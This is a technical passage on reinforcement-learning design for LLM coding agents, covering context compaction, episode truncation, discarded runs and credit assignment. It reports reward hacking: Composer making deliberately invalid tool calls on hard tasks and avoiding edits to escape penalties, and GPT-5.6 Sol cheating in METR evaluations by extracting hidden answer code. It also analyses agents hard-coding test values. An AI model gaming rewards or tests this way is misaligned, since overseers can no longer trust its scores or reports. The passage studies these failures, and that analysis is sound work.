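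$$\mathbb{E}[r_t \mid h_t, a_t] = \hat{r}(z_t, a_t), \qquad P(z_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t) = \hat{P}(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t).$$

The agent state must predict the reward as well as the full history does, and it must predict the next agent state as well as the full history does. If both conditions hold, dynamic programming works on agent states. This method computes the value of each action from the values of what can follow it:

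$$Q(z, a) = \hat{r}(z, a) + \gamma \sum_{z'} \hat{P}(z' \mid z, a) \max_{a'} Q(z', a').$$

Choosing the action with the highest $Q$ is then as good as the best policy that uses the whole history.

Suppose two runs of the repair task produce the same summary: "The bug is in the date parser. Next, overwrite parser.py with the corrected version." In one run, the agent had seen that the user had unsaved edits in parser.py, so it should ask before writing to the file. In the other, nobody was editing the file, so it should go ahead. An agent that has only the summary must treat both cases the same way.

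Whether this summary breaks the conditions depends on the reward. If the reward depends only on the tests, as it did for run C, the missing fact does not lower the score. If a run succeeds only when the user's work also survives, the expected rewards differ and the first condition fails. A developer who adds something to the reward may therefore also have to change what the summaries contain.

Suppose the user was editing the file in 20% of the runs that led to this summary. Overwriting then appears to have a value of 0.8, but this figure also depends on how the agent behaved earlier. If the agent learned to ask users to save their work at the start of a run, overwriting after the same summary would be less risky, and its value would rise towards 1. Sinha and Mahajan describe how this affects Q-learning, a standard method that estimates $Q$ from experience. Under certain conditions it still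 settles on fixed values, but these depend on the policy used to collect the data, and the actions with the highest values may not be the best ones.

In an ordinary MDP with discounting and no time limit, some optimal policy always takes the same action in a given state. This guarantee also fails with an imperfect agent state. Sinha and Mahajan describe a corridor where the correct button changes from cell to cell in a known order. A correct press gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent forward, while a wrong press gives −1 and sends it back to the start. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that follows the order by counting its steps earns a total discounted reward of 10. Different cells look the same, so an agent that always presses the same button for a given observation earns only about 4 at best.

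Acting at random can also help. Suppose one of two fixes is correct, each is equally likely, and the agent's summary doesn't record which one it has tried. An agent that always makes the same choice has a 50% chance of ever succeeding. One that picks at random on each of ten turns has a more than 99.9% chance, provided a failed fix does no lasting damage. An agent that records its failed attempt needs at most two tries.

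Policy-gradient training still works with an imperfect agent state. The update uses $\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid z_t)$ in place of $\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$, and methods such as GRPO use the actual result of each run, so they do not rely on the dynamic-programming equation. They may find only a locally good policy. An imperfect state affects PPO more when it relies on its critic's predictions, because a critic that reads only the context cannot distinguish the two parser.py cases.

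For summaries that nearly meet the two conditions, Sinha and Mahajan bound how far the resulting dynamic-programming policy can fall short of the best one:

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left[\varepsilon + \gamma\,\delta\,\rho(V)\right].$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the average error in predicting rewards, with early turns weighted more, and $\delta$ is the corresponding error in predicting the next agent state. $\rho(V)$ measures how much values differ between agent states. The bound is weak for long runs. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0$, it allows a loss of 2, although the highest possible return in the repair task is 1.

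### Compaction inside a run

Compaction replaces older text in the context with a shorter version. It changes the agent state but not the world state, since writing a summary doesn't change any files. Developers can place this step in the environment or in the policy. If the harness calls a separate model to write the summary, the summary is an observation like any other tool output, and training the agent does not improve it. If the agent's own model writes the summary, its tokens are actions, and training can make good summaries more probable.

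In theory, compaction can never raise the best achievable return, because an ideal agent with the full history could ignore whatever it didn't need. But real models get worse as their context grows. In *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*, Cao and Xie (2026) gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model 64 unrelated multiplication problems in one prompt. When the model kept its whole reasoning trace, it got 46.9% of the problems right overall, but less than 5% of the last few. They then cut the trace every 2,048 tokens and let the model continue from the question and at most 256 tokens of carried-over text.

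| What the model continued from | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Whole trace | 46.9% |
| Last 256 tokens, copied | 74.0% |
| Summary by an untrained model, plus the last 128 tokens | 72.9% |
| Summary by a trained model, plus the last 128 tokens | 82.2% |
| Summary written by a rule that knows the task, plus the last 128 tokens | 87.5% |

Most of the gain came from shortening the context, and an untrained summariser did no better than copying the end of the trace. Training raised the share of summaries that stated which problems were done from 51.8% to 90.0%. The test involves no tools or hidden files, so the whole trace contained everything the model needed, and accuracy dropped because the model failed to use that information.

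Cao and Xie trained their summariser without checking any answers. They took text that the unchanged solver had written after seeing the full trace, and measured how much less probable that text became when the solver saw only the summary. A good summary barely lowers this probability. This criterion resembles the second condition above, but a summary that meets it preserves the solver's existing behaviour, including any mistakes the solver would have made with the full trace.

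The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a different training signal for a coding model made by Cursor, a programming software company. When Composer 2's context fills up during a run, the model summarizes its work and continues from the summary, several times if necessary. The run becomes a chain of separate generations, and the final reward applies to every token the model produced in the chain, including the summaries.

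Cursor subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The average for the earlier runs A to D was 0.75, so every token in run B would have an advantage of 0.25 before Cursor applies its other rewards and length penalty. If the model had written two summaries during the run, their tokens would also get 0.25, even if one summary left out an important file and the agent succeeded only because it found the file again. Cao and Xie object to outcome rewards because the result depends on everything that happens after a summary, so it doesn't isolate how good the summary was.

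Self-summarisation allows training on runs that exceed the context window, as Cassano and Rush point out in *Training Composer for longer horizons*. According to daily.dev's digest of their post, which has the same title, Cursor found that self-summarisation halved the error from compaction and used a fifth of the tokens compared with a carefully engineered summarisation prompt. In one run of 170 turns, the model repeatedly compressed more than 100,000 tokens to about 1,000. These are Cursor's own results on its own model.

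Cursor's formula for the policy conditions each action on the full history, but after a summary the model no longer sees that history. Training software must therefore compute a token's new probability from the context the model had when it wrote the token. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.9 given the summary and would have 0.5 given the full history. Computing the new probability from the full history would give an importance ratio of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 even if the weights had not changed.

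### Learning when to compact

Most harnesses compact the context when it is nearly full, which may happen while the agent is still searching for a bug. *AutoCompact* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave a coding agent a `compact()` action that it could use at any time, for example after locating the bug and before editing. The action replaces earlier text with a summary and keeps the original task.

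The base model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, rarely used the compaction action even when the prompt contained rules for it. During data collection, a stronger model, GPT-5.5-Codex, therefore judged whether the agent compacted at a sensible point, whether the summary was accurate, and whether the next actions followed from it. This judge replaced faulty outputs before the harness executed them, so the run continued from the corrected version. The base model then learned to imitate 1,052 of these corrected runs.

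In a second stage, the agent trained with GRPO on eight runs per task, with a reward of 1 if the final code passed the tests and 0 otherwise. The software split each run wherever compaction had rewritten the context, so it could compute every token's probability from the text the model had seen. All segments of a run were given the same advantage.

| Method | Context limit | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-PolyBench Verified |
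|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, full history | 256K | 30.4% | 19.5% |
| Base model, compaction when nearly full | 16K | 28.8% | 18.6% |
| CompactionRL, trained to summarise when nearly full | 16K | 32.7% | 19.8% |
| AutoCompact after imitation only | 256K | 32.2% | 21.7% |
| AutoCompact after both stages | 256K | 39.6% | 24.5% |

No run in the 256K setting reached the point of forced compaction, so AutoCompact's gain cannot come from avoiding overflow. But reinforcement learning accounted for 7.4 of the 9.2 points gained on SWE-bench Verified, and this stage trained the agent in both coding and compaction. The comparison does not include the base model trained with the same reinforcement learning but without compaction.

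A further test partly fills this gap. The researchers ran the trained agent but ignored its calls to `compact()`, so it kept its full history. With a budget of $0.10 per task, the agent scored 19.9 points higher with compaction than without it. At $4.00, the difference was 1.9 points. Compaction therefore mattered most when tokens were scarce, and most of the gain at larger budgets came from better behaviour learned in training. The 1.9 points may still overstate the benefit of compaction, since the agent had trained with it and was less used to working without it.

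Reinforcement learning also appears to have improved the summaries, although they were not part of the reward. The share of summaries that left out important facts about the task or the files fell from 3.1% to 0.2%, and the share without a concrete next action fell from 8.2% to 2.2%. These figures come from a keyword search with manual spot checks, which can miss subtler faults. In one run before reinforcement learning, the agent noted an unresolved syntax error in its summary but proposed finishing anyway. The summary left out no information, but the run failed because of the error.

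### Keeping selected observations

An agent can also keep its context short by choosing which observations to retain. In *PABU*, by Jiang, Ge and colleagues (2026), the model predicts before each action how far the task has progressed and whether it should save the latest observation. The context then consists of the request, the current stage of progress, the actions already tried at that stage, the actions now available, the saved observations and the latest one. *PABU* calls this a belief state, but notes that it isn't a probability distribution over world states.

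Progress alone is not enough to describe the state, because two agents may both have reached the stage "find the mug" when only one has checked the cupboard. PABU's list of attempted actions distinguishes these cases and keeps the agent from repeating a failed attempt.

Jiang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model by imitation on successful runs and tested it in eight environments from the AgentGym collection. It completed 81.0% of tasks, compared with 65.4% for the best earlier model trained for these environments. The difference is 15.6 percentage points, which they report as a relative improvement of 23.9%. The largest gain was on ScienceWorld, from 42.0% to 85.5%, but they generated new training runs from known solutions for that environment, so the state design does not account for the whole gain. On two smaller tests, with weather and film databases, PABU scored lower than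 the earlier model.

A test on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, isolates the effect better. Using a 1-billion-parameter model with the full history, Jiang and colleagues first replaced actions in the training data that did not advance the task with the next useful action. This raised the success rate from 48.5% to 84.5%. Replacing the full history with PABU's compact state then raised it to 90.0%. The compact state halved the number of input tokens, but output tokens rose by about 70% because the model also had to write its predictions.

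The information an agent needs to keep depends on the task. In Wordle, a word-guessing game, the agent needs its earlier guesses and the feedback on them. In ALFWorld, the actions it had tried and the actions currently available mattered more than old observations. A summarization rule that works in one environment may therefore drop essential information in another.

### Runs that branch

Once a harness deletes text from the context, no single sequence can record a run as the model saw it. Suppose the harness removes the model's private reasoning after each turn. The model receives instruction $u$ and writes reasoning $r_1$ and command $c_1$, which produces output $o_1$. On the next turn, the model sees $u, c_1, o_1$ and writes $r_2$ and $c_2$. A flat record $u, r_1, c_1, o_1, r_2, c_2$ would place $r_1$ in the context of the second response, although the model no longer had it. The correct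 training data form a tree with two branches, $u, r_1, c_1$ and $u, c_1, o_1, r_2, c_2$, which share only $u$.

Sub-agents create branches too. If the coding agent asks four copies of itself to search different folders, each copy may start from the same text and continue separately. The *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from the Chinese technology company Kuaishou, describes how to train on such trees efficiently. If four branches share 10,000 tokens and each adds 5,000, processing them separately takes 60,000 tokens, while the tree contains only 30,000.

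Kuaishou's method, Tree Training, lays out the tree as one long sequence and lets each token attend only to text on its own path from the root. It restores each token's original position and adjusts each token's weight in the loss. The gradient is the same as from training on every path separately, and Kuaishou reports speedups of up to 6.2 times.

Training on every path separately can overweight the responses that the paths share. A response that comes before four branches counts four times if each path includes it as a training target. The policy gradient counts each action once, so a developer who wants the exact gradient has to correct the loss weights.

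The tree also describes only the contexts. Sub-agents working in the same project share one world state, so if one edits parser.py while another is reading it, the second agent's observation depends on an action outside its own path.

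## Setting where an episode starts, stops and is counted

So far, each run has been one episode that began with the instruction and ended when the agent stopped. Real runs often end differently. A harness may stop the coding agent after 40 turns or when it has used up its tokens, and a developer may then leave the run out of the training data. These decisions can change which behaviour training favours.

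### Termination and truncation

*Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard software interface for reinforcement-learning environments, distinguishes two ways an episode can end. An episode terminates when the environment reaches a state after which no further reward is possible. A time limit truncates an episode when the agent could still have kept acting and earning rewards. For example, if a race terminates after a fixed number of laps, the agent should plan for exactly that number, but if training only truncates the race there, the agent should drive as if it would continue.

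In the repair task, run A terminates when the agent sends its final message. Run B needs 40 turns, so the harness would truncate it if the limit were 30.

The difference matters most to a critic. After a turn with reward $r$ that leads to history $h'$, the critic's training target is

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the task is over,} \\ r + \gamma V(h') & \text{if it could continue.} \end{cases}$$

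The second line uses the critic's estimate $V(h')$ in place of rewards not observed in training, which is called bootstrapping. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes the common mistake of using the first line for truncated episodes too.

Suppose an agent that has found the bug fixes it 80% of the time if it can continue. The limit cuts off a quarter of the runs at this point, and the training software records a return of 0 for them. The critic then learns a value of 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 instead of 0.8. If the agent later becomes faster and fewer runs reach the limit, this estimate rises, although finding the bug is worth the same as before.

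Pardo and colleagues show the effect on a small grid. One corner pays 50, the opposite corner pays 20, each move costs 1, and the episode stops after three steps. They trained three agents:

| Treatment of the three-step limit | What the agent learned |
|---|---|
| An ordinary ending, with the remaining time hidden | Head for the nearest goal, even if it is out of reach |
| Part of the task, with the remaining time visible | Head for the nearest goal if there is time, otherwise stay put |
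| An artificial cut-off, with bootstrapping | Head for the goal that pays 50 |

The second and third policies are each correct for a different task, while the first is wrong for both. Bootstrapping also worked on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, where an agent trained on 200-step episodes could hop for at least a million steps. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports significant improvements from bootstrapping at time limits, particularly for simulated robots that reach the limit more often.

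GRPO cannot use this remedy because it has no critic to estimate the missing value.

### When the limit belongs to the task

A limit on episode length is part of the task if it also applies when the agent is in use. If a programmer will pay for at most 40 turns, a repair that is unfinished at turn 40 is a failure and should score 0. That score is misleading if the developer chose 40 turns only to save computing time in training.

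When the time limit is part of the task, the remaining time is part of the state. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which the agent can wait, which gives no reward, or jump, which gives a reward of 1 followed by −1 on every later step. The best plan is to wait and jump on the last step. An agent that doesn't observe the remaining time can't learn this plan, and its best option is never to jump.

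A language model can in principle count the turns in its history, which is enough if the limit never changes. But limits often vary, and compaction may delete the turns the model would have to count. It is safer for the harness to print the remaining turns and tokens in the context.

An agent that knows the limit can also learn behaviour that makes sense only at the end of an episode. When episodes lasted 300 steps and the Hopper agent could see the remaining time, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end, which gained distance but would have made it fall if the episode had continued. A coding agent trained with a visible limit might similarly learn to add a crude workaround in its last few turns.

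The length of the limit affects how well training works. Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues (2026), in *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, treat the token limit $H$ as part of the decision problem. They divide it by the average number of tokens $T$ that the model needs, before training, to reach its first correct solution:

$$\xi = \frac{H}{\mathbb{E}[T]}.$$

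Let $\xi$ be the token limit divided by the average number of tokens a problem takes. When $\xi$ is close to 0, successful runs are too rare to learn from. When it is very large, training is stable but each round adds little. In experiments on reasoning benchmarks, learning was most efficient with $\xi$ between 1.5 and 2.0, which means a limit of 15,000 to 20,000 tokens for a problem that takes 10,000 on average. If the limit stays fixed, $\xi$ rises as the model learns to use fewer tokens, so a limit that suits the start of training may later be too high.

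The theory covers single responses without tools, and its reward is larger for earlier solutions, so the exact range may not apply to agents. But the general pattern fits Wang and Ammanabrolu's result that a small model learned software repair with 40 tool calls but not with 10 calls and a shorter context.

### Over-long runs: fail, leave out or continue

The simplest way to handle a run that hits the limit is to score it as a failure. This discourages long runs, but it also penalises sound work that was cut off. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, instead left truncated responses out of the update. This over-long filtering raised its score on AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems, from 30 to 36.

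*DAPO* also introduced a penalty that grows gradually from 0 at 16,384 tokens to 1 at the limit of 20,480, so a response of 18,432 tokens loses 0.5. Adding this penalty after other changes raised the score from 38 to 41.

Other teams found that the benefit of filtering depends on the length limit. In *Part I* (2025), a comparison of common training techniques, filtering helped considerably at 8,000 tokens but much less at 20,000. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) also reports a benefit at 8,000 tokens, but at 32,000 the model did better and wrote more concisely without filtering. This is probably because a short limit often cuts off good reasoning, which is then wrongly labeled a failure. In *Part I*, the responses that ran past the longer limit were more often endless repetition, which deserves a low score.

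Filtering can also make outputs longer. In *UloRL*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2025) saw length increase rapidly, so they gave over-long responses a reward of 0. In *VL Norm* (2025), filtering produced the longest responses on the number game Countdown, and neither filtering nor the gradual penalty improved results.

Cursor reviews part of this mixed record in its report on Composer 2. It credits one finding to the paper that introduced Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, but the wording matches *Part I*. Cursor kept over-long runs in training because filtering them out showed no benefit in its own small-scale tests. Such runs were uncommon anyway, since Composer 2 can summarise its work and continue.

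Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, explain why filtering out truncated runs can encourage longer runs. Let $C$ be the event that a run finishes within the limit. They prove that if truncated runs are left out of both policy and critic training, and the critic is accurate, training maximises $\mathbb{E}[R \mid C]$, the average reward of finished runs, instead of $\mathbb{E}[R]$. Suppose one policy finishes 90% of its runs and succeeds in 60% of those, while another finishes 10% and succeeds in 80%. The first solves 54% of all tasks and the second 8%, but the second has the higher average reward among finished runs.

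The same thing happened in an experiment with a 9-billion-parameter model on programming problems, with a limit of 32,768 tokens. When Zhou and colleagues filtered both updates, the reward of finished runs rose, but the share of truncated runs approached 100% and the overall reward stayed low. Without filtering, the reward collapsed repeatedly. Filtering only the policy's update worked best, although the reward still dropped sharply near step 160.

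A short calculation shows why the critic should keep the truncated runs. If the policy's update leaves them out and subtracts a baseline $b$, its expected value is

$$P(C)\,\nabla \mathbb{E}[R \mid C] + \left(\mathbb{E}[R \mid C] - b\right)\nabla P(C).$$

The second term changes the probability of finishing. It is zero if $b$ is the average over finished runs only. If $b$ also includes truncated runs with lower scores, the term is positive and training makes finishing more likely.

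This suggests that a developer who filters out runs in GRPO should still count those runs' scores in the group average. Suppose three finished runs score 1, 1 and 0, and a truncated run scores 0. The average of all four is 0.5, so the finished runs have advantages of 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, which add up to a net push towards finishing. The advantages would add up to zero if the developer used the average of only the finished runs, about 0.67.

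The third treatment is to continue the run later. Du and colleagues divide a limit of 128,000 tokens into eight segments. Responses that end within a segment are used for training immediately, while the others resume in the next round. In a test with a 64,000-token limit, using four segments cut the time per training step from 1,240 to 601 seconds.

The weights change between segments, so different parts of one response come from different policies. Du and colleagues ignored this difference and treated the whole response as if the current weights had produced it, which gave better results than correcting each segment separately. Continuing a response also only postpones the decision about how to score an unfinished one, since a response that reaches 128,000 tokens still gets a 0.

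Most of this evidence comes from single responses to maths and programming problems. A maths response cut off before its answer leaves nothing to grade, but tests can still check a coding agent's project after the agent is cut off, and the agent may have fixed the bug even though it never sent its final message.

### Discarded runs and Cursor's training on live use

Cursor also trains its Composer models on the work of real users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, so Cursor gives users the current version of the model, converts their responses into rewards and updates the weights. It then runs the new version through its test suites and releases it if they show no significant regression.

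One cycle uses billions of tokens and takes about five hours, so the data come from the weights being updated or from nearly identical ones. In a comparison between versions of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often after this training, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%.

The training also produced two unwanted behaviours. One arose because Cursor originally discarded examples with an invalid tool call. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward.

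Suppose the agent has a 20% chance of success, and success scores +1 and failure −1. An attempt is worth

$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times (-1) = -0.6.$$

A discarded run contributes nothing to the update, so its reward is effectively 0. Breaking the call therefore has a higher expected reward than attempting the task whenever the chance of success is below 50%. The model doesn't need to plan this, because the updates make attempts at hard tasks less probable and broken calls correspondingly more probable.

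Subtracting an average score doesn't solve the problem if the average covers only the remaining runs. Suppose half the runs on a task start well and succeed 80% of the time, while the other half start badly and succeed 20% of the time. If success scores 1 and failure scores -1, an agent that attempts all the runs succeeds in 50% of them and averages 0. If it breaks a call whenever a run starts badly, it succeeds in only 40%, but the average score of the runs that Cursor keeps rises to 0.6. Zhou and colleagues found the same conditional objective for truncated runs.

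Cursor fixed the problem by including broken tool calls as negative examples. If a broken call scores −1, an attempt with any chance of success has a higher expected score. Discarding runs is safe only if the agent cannot influence which ones are discarded. A random server failure meets this condition, but a timeout may not, because the agent chooses the commands that cause it.

The second behaviour involved edits, which determined part of the reward. The model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it could not lose points for code it had not written. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward function, which Jackson and colleagues do not describe further, kept the incentive to ask from ever reversing. Cursor caught the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate. Otherwise,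 the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply.

The gain from asking a question can also depend on where the episode ends. If an edit has a 40% chance of being good, making it is worth −0.2 on the same scale, while asking a question that ends the episode is worth 0. If the episode instead continued through the user's answer to the eventual edit, the model would still face the risk of a bad edit, so it would gain from asking only if the answer improved the edit.

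Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with, because real users notice when the agent fails them. This argument applies only to failures that affect the reward, and the rule for invalid calls removed failures from the data before users' dissatisfaction could affect it.

### Counting runs in an evaluation

An evaluator faces the same choice when some runs break the rules. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes how METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's 50% time horizon. METR gives the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day, then estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

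METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The table shows how the estimated horizon changes depending on how such runs are treated. For comparison, it also includes an invented task with ten runs: two honest successes, four honest failures and four cases of cheating.

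| Treatment of cheating runs | Success rate on the invented task | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 2 of 10 = 20% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop | 2 of 6 = 33% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | 6 of 10 = 60% | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Dropping the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. It also biases the remaining sample if the model cheats more often on tasks it cannot solve honestly.

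The three treatments measure different things. Counting cheating as failure, which is METR's standard method, estimates how often the model completes a task within the rules. This may understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to complete some of those tasks without cheating. Counting cheating as success estimates how often the model gets a passing score by any means.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. METR also believes the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the gap between the figures may change with the harness.

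### Work without clean episodes

Some work has no obvious end. Suppose a coding agent fixes a failing test on Monday but introduces another bug, which the user finds on Tuesday and asks the agent to fix. If each run is an episode and both sets of tests pass, both runs score 1, and their average is the same as for an agent that did the job properly the first time. The score for an episode covering both days could reflect the state of the project when the user returned.

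Waiting for the user can mean that feedback concerns an outdated version of the model. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer currently receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. They expect tasks to grow longer, with the agent returning to the user only every few hours or less often. Feedback will then be rarer but clearer, because the user will judge a complete result. With a new version every five hours, a response that arrives after a day concerns weights from about five versions ago.

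Cursor's measure of whether edits persist in the codebase captures some of these later effects. But an edit can also persist because nobody has looked at it again, and the measure would not include the unsaved work that run C destroyed.

Formally, termination means that no reward follows the stop. This is rarely true for a coding agent, since its code stays in use and a server it started may keep running. One remedy is to add an estimate of the value of what the agent leaves behind to the final score, much as bootstrapping does for a truncated episode. Pardo and colleagues note that bootstrapping is valid for any early stop. But the estimate has to be reliable, and the long-term value of a code change is much harder to predict than the next steps of a hopping robot.

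Live systems also cannot be reset to their starting state, as simulations easily can. This matters for GRPO, which compares several runs that begin from the same state. Cursor runs each training environment in its own virtual machine and can copy the machine's files and memory, even mid-run. Internet traffic passes through a service that restricts the agent's requests. These restrictions are necessary because restoring the machine does not undo a payment or recall an email.

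A real user's request happens once, in a project that keeps changing, so developers usually have no group of comparable attempts. They can use a critic or the average reward on other users' tasks as the baseline, but a plain average overrates attempts at easy tasks and underrates attempts at hard ones. Jackson and colleagues find the signal from live use noisy and need large batches to make progress, even when the data come from the current weights.

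The Hopper result suggests that training on short stretches can prepare an agent for open-ended work. Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting states in such training, because an agent that always starts from the same point may never reach many of the situations it needs to learn about. A developer could start some episodes from copies of half-finished or recently damaged projects. The agent would then practise handling the later effects of earlier work, although the developer would still have to simulate users' reactions.

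## Scoring the outcome and assigning credit to steps

When an episode ends, the developer's software has to convert the result into a score and divide that score among the turns that led to the result. An error in the score carries over into the credit for every turn.

### Tests, final states and judges

Automated tests are the usual way to score code, but a wrong repair can pass them, for example if the agent hard-codes the one value the test checks for. A correct repair can also fail, for example if a test requires the exact wording of an error message.

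A final-state check compares the environment with a description of the goal, such as a reservation in the airline's database. It covers only what its designer thought to include. Comparing the project's files before and after run C would not reveal the user's lost edits, because the user had never saved them to disk. A strict comparison may also reject a sound repair for changing an unexpected file.

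A judge is usually another language model that reads the transcript. It can assess things that tests rarely cover, such as whether the agent should have asked before overwriting a file. But it may miss whatever the transcript leaves out, and a confident closing message may mislead it. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, warns that a model judging its own steps may systematically overrate them.

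Scoring errors do the most damage when the agent can influence them. Suppose a correct repair fails the tests 10% of the time and a wrong one passes 20% of the time. If the agent repairs the bug with probability $p$, its expected score is

$$0.9p + 0.2(1-p) = 0.2 + 0.7p.$$

The score still rises with $p$, so these errors weaken the training signal by 30% without changing its direction. But if the agent can make wrong repairs pass more often by hard-coding values, training reinforces the hard-coding because it raises the score without improving the repairs.

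Partial scores can also favour an agent that completes fewer tasks. WebShop, the simulated online shop, grades how well a purchase matches the request on a scale from 0 to 100. *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of assigning credit there. One agent averaged 84.9 points and made a perfect purchase in 67.4% of tasks, while another averaged 83.6 points but did so in 72.8%. Training had rewarded both agents only for perfect purchases.

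### One score for forty decisions

If only the tests count, the four reference runs have an average score of 0.75, as before. If we don't divide by the spread of the scores, every token in run D gets an advantage of −0.75 and every token in runs A, B and C gets +0.25. This includes the tokens in run C's overwrite and in the dead ends of run B's long search.

More data can fix the problem of dead ends, because if a useless command is equally common in successful and failed runs, its positive and negative updates cancel on average.

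The averaging can take thousands of runs, though. Suppose a command raises the chance of success from 50% to 52%. A developer needs about 5,000 runs with the command and 5,000 without it for this difference to reach two standard errors. If the command raises the chance from 40% to 60%, about 50 of each are enough.

Zhang first estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is about 100 times worse in a 100-turn run than in a single-turn task. He later explains that the noise also depends on the baseline and on how the actions' gradients vary together, so there is no general multiplier. The later statement is more accurate because the number of runs needed depends heavily on how much each action matters.

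The score doesn't include the harm from the overwrite, so more data will not fix the problem. Suppose the developer changes the score so that a run succeeds only if the user's work also survives. Run C then scores 0, the average falls to 0.5, and every token in C gets an advantage of −0.5. This penalizes the overwrite, but also the turns in which the agent found the bug. Better credit assignment can separate the two, but only after the developer corrects the score.

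### Value estimates for each turn

One remedy is a critic that makes a prediction for each turn, as in Turn-PPO. The credit for a turn is then the reward plus the change in the prediction:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t).$$

With the corrected score and $\gamma = 1$, the important turns of run C might look like this:

| Turn | Prediction before | Prediction after | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
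| Runs the failing test | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| Opens parser.py | 0.6 | 0.8 | +0.2 |
| Overwrites the user's edits | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Reports that the test passes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The credits add up to −0.5, the same as the run's advantage, but the useful turns now have positive credit.

This works only if the critic can detect that the overwrite did damage. If its input contains no sign of the unsaved edits, its prediction may stay at 0.8 until the final score arrives, and the harmless closing message then gets the −0.8. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) spreads prediction errors backwards by adding later values of $\delta$ to a turn's credit, each multiplied by $\gamma\lambda$ for each turn of distance. A larger $\lambda$ makes the credit depend more on the actual result and less on the critic, but also makes it noisier.

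A developer can also give the critic information that the agent lacks. Zhang describes SWEET-RL, whose critic sees the correct answer and the rest of the run. The critic operates only during training, so the agent does not need this information after training.

### Process rewards

A process reward scores an intermediate step directly. Math-Shepherd, one of the methods in Zhang's survey, samples several continuations from each step of a maths solution and labels the step correct if enough of them reach the right answer. For an agent, every continuation has to run tools in a real environment, which takes a lot of time and compute. AgentPRM therefore learns its step scores from the critic's predictions on successive turns, and the AgentPRM paper reports that this needs an eighth as many samples.

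Individual agent steps are also hard to grade. For example, the quality of a search query depends on what it returns. One approach in the survey automatically checks turns with verifiable results, such as those that run code, and uses a language model to judge the others.

How the developer combines the step scores also matters, because adding them can rank a wrong solution above a correct one. Suppose a correct solution has two sound steps that score 0.9 each, and a wrong one has the same two steps followed by a fatal error that scores 0.1. The correct solution totals 1.8 and the wrong one 1.9. PURE avoids this by valuing a solution by the lowest score among its remaining steps, which gives the correct solution 0.9 and the wrong one 0.1.

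The scale of the scores can distort credit too. IGPO rewards a turn by the increase in the logarithm of the estimated chance of success. A turn that raises the chance from 1% to 2% gets a reward of 0.69, while one that raises it from 50% to 60% gets only 0.18, although the second adds ten times as many percentage points.

### Progress bonuses and the shaping theorem

Developers sometimes add a bonus for visible progress, such as reproducing the bug, to the reward for success. This is called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses leave the best policy of an MDP unchanged. One gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and pays this bonus for a move from $s$ to $s'$:

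$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

When we add up the discounted bonuses over an episode, each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the two ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is 0 wherever an episode can end, the total bonus is $-\Phi(s_0)$. No policy can change the starting state, so the bonus shifts every policy's return by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged.

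Suppose the coding agent has two turns. In the first turn, it can write a script that reproduces the bug or open the file named in the error message. In the second, it submits a repair. Writing the script first leads to success 60% of the time, and opening the file first leads to success 80% of the time. The table shows the expected returns with $\gamma = 1$.

| First turn | Success only | Flat bonus of 0.3 for reproducing the bug | Potential of 0.3 after reproducing the bug |
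|---|---|---|---|
| Write the script | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 | 0.6 + 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.6 |
| Open the file | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The flat bonus makes the worse choice look better. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the potential-based bonus adds 0.27 ($0.9 \times 0.3$) when the agent reproduces the bug and subtracts 0.3 on the next turn. Discounting reduces that loss to 0.27, so the two cancel and opening the file remains the best choice.

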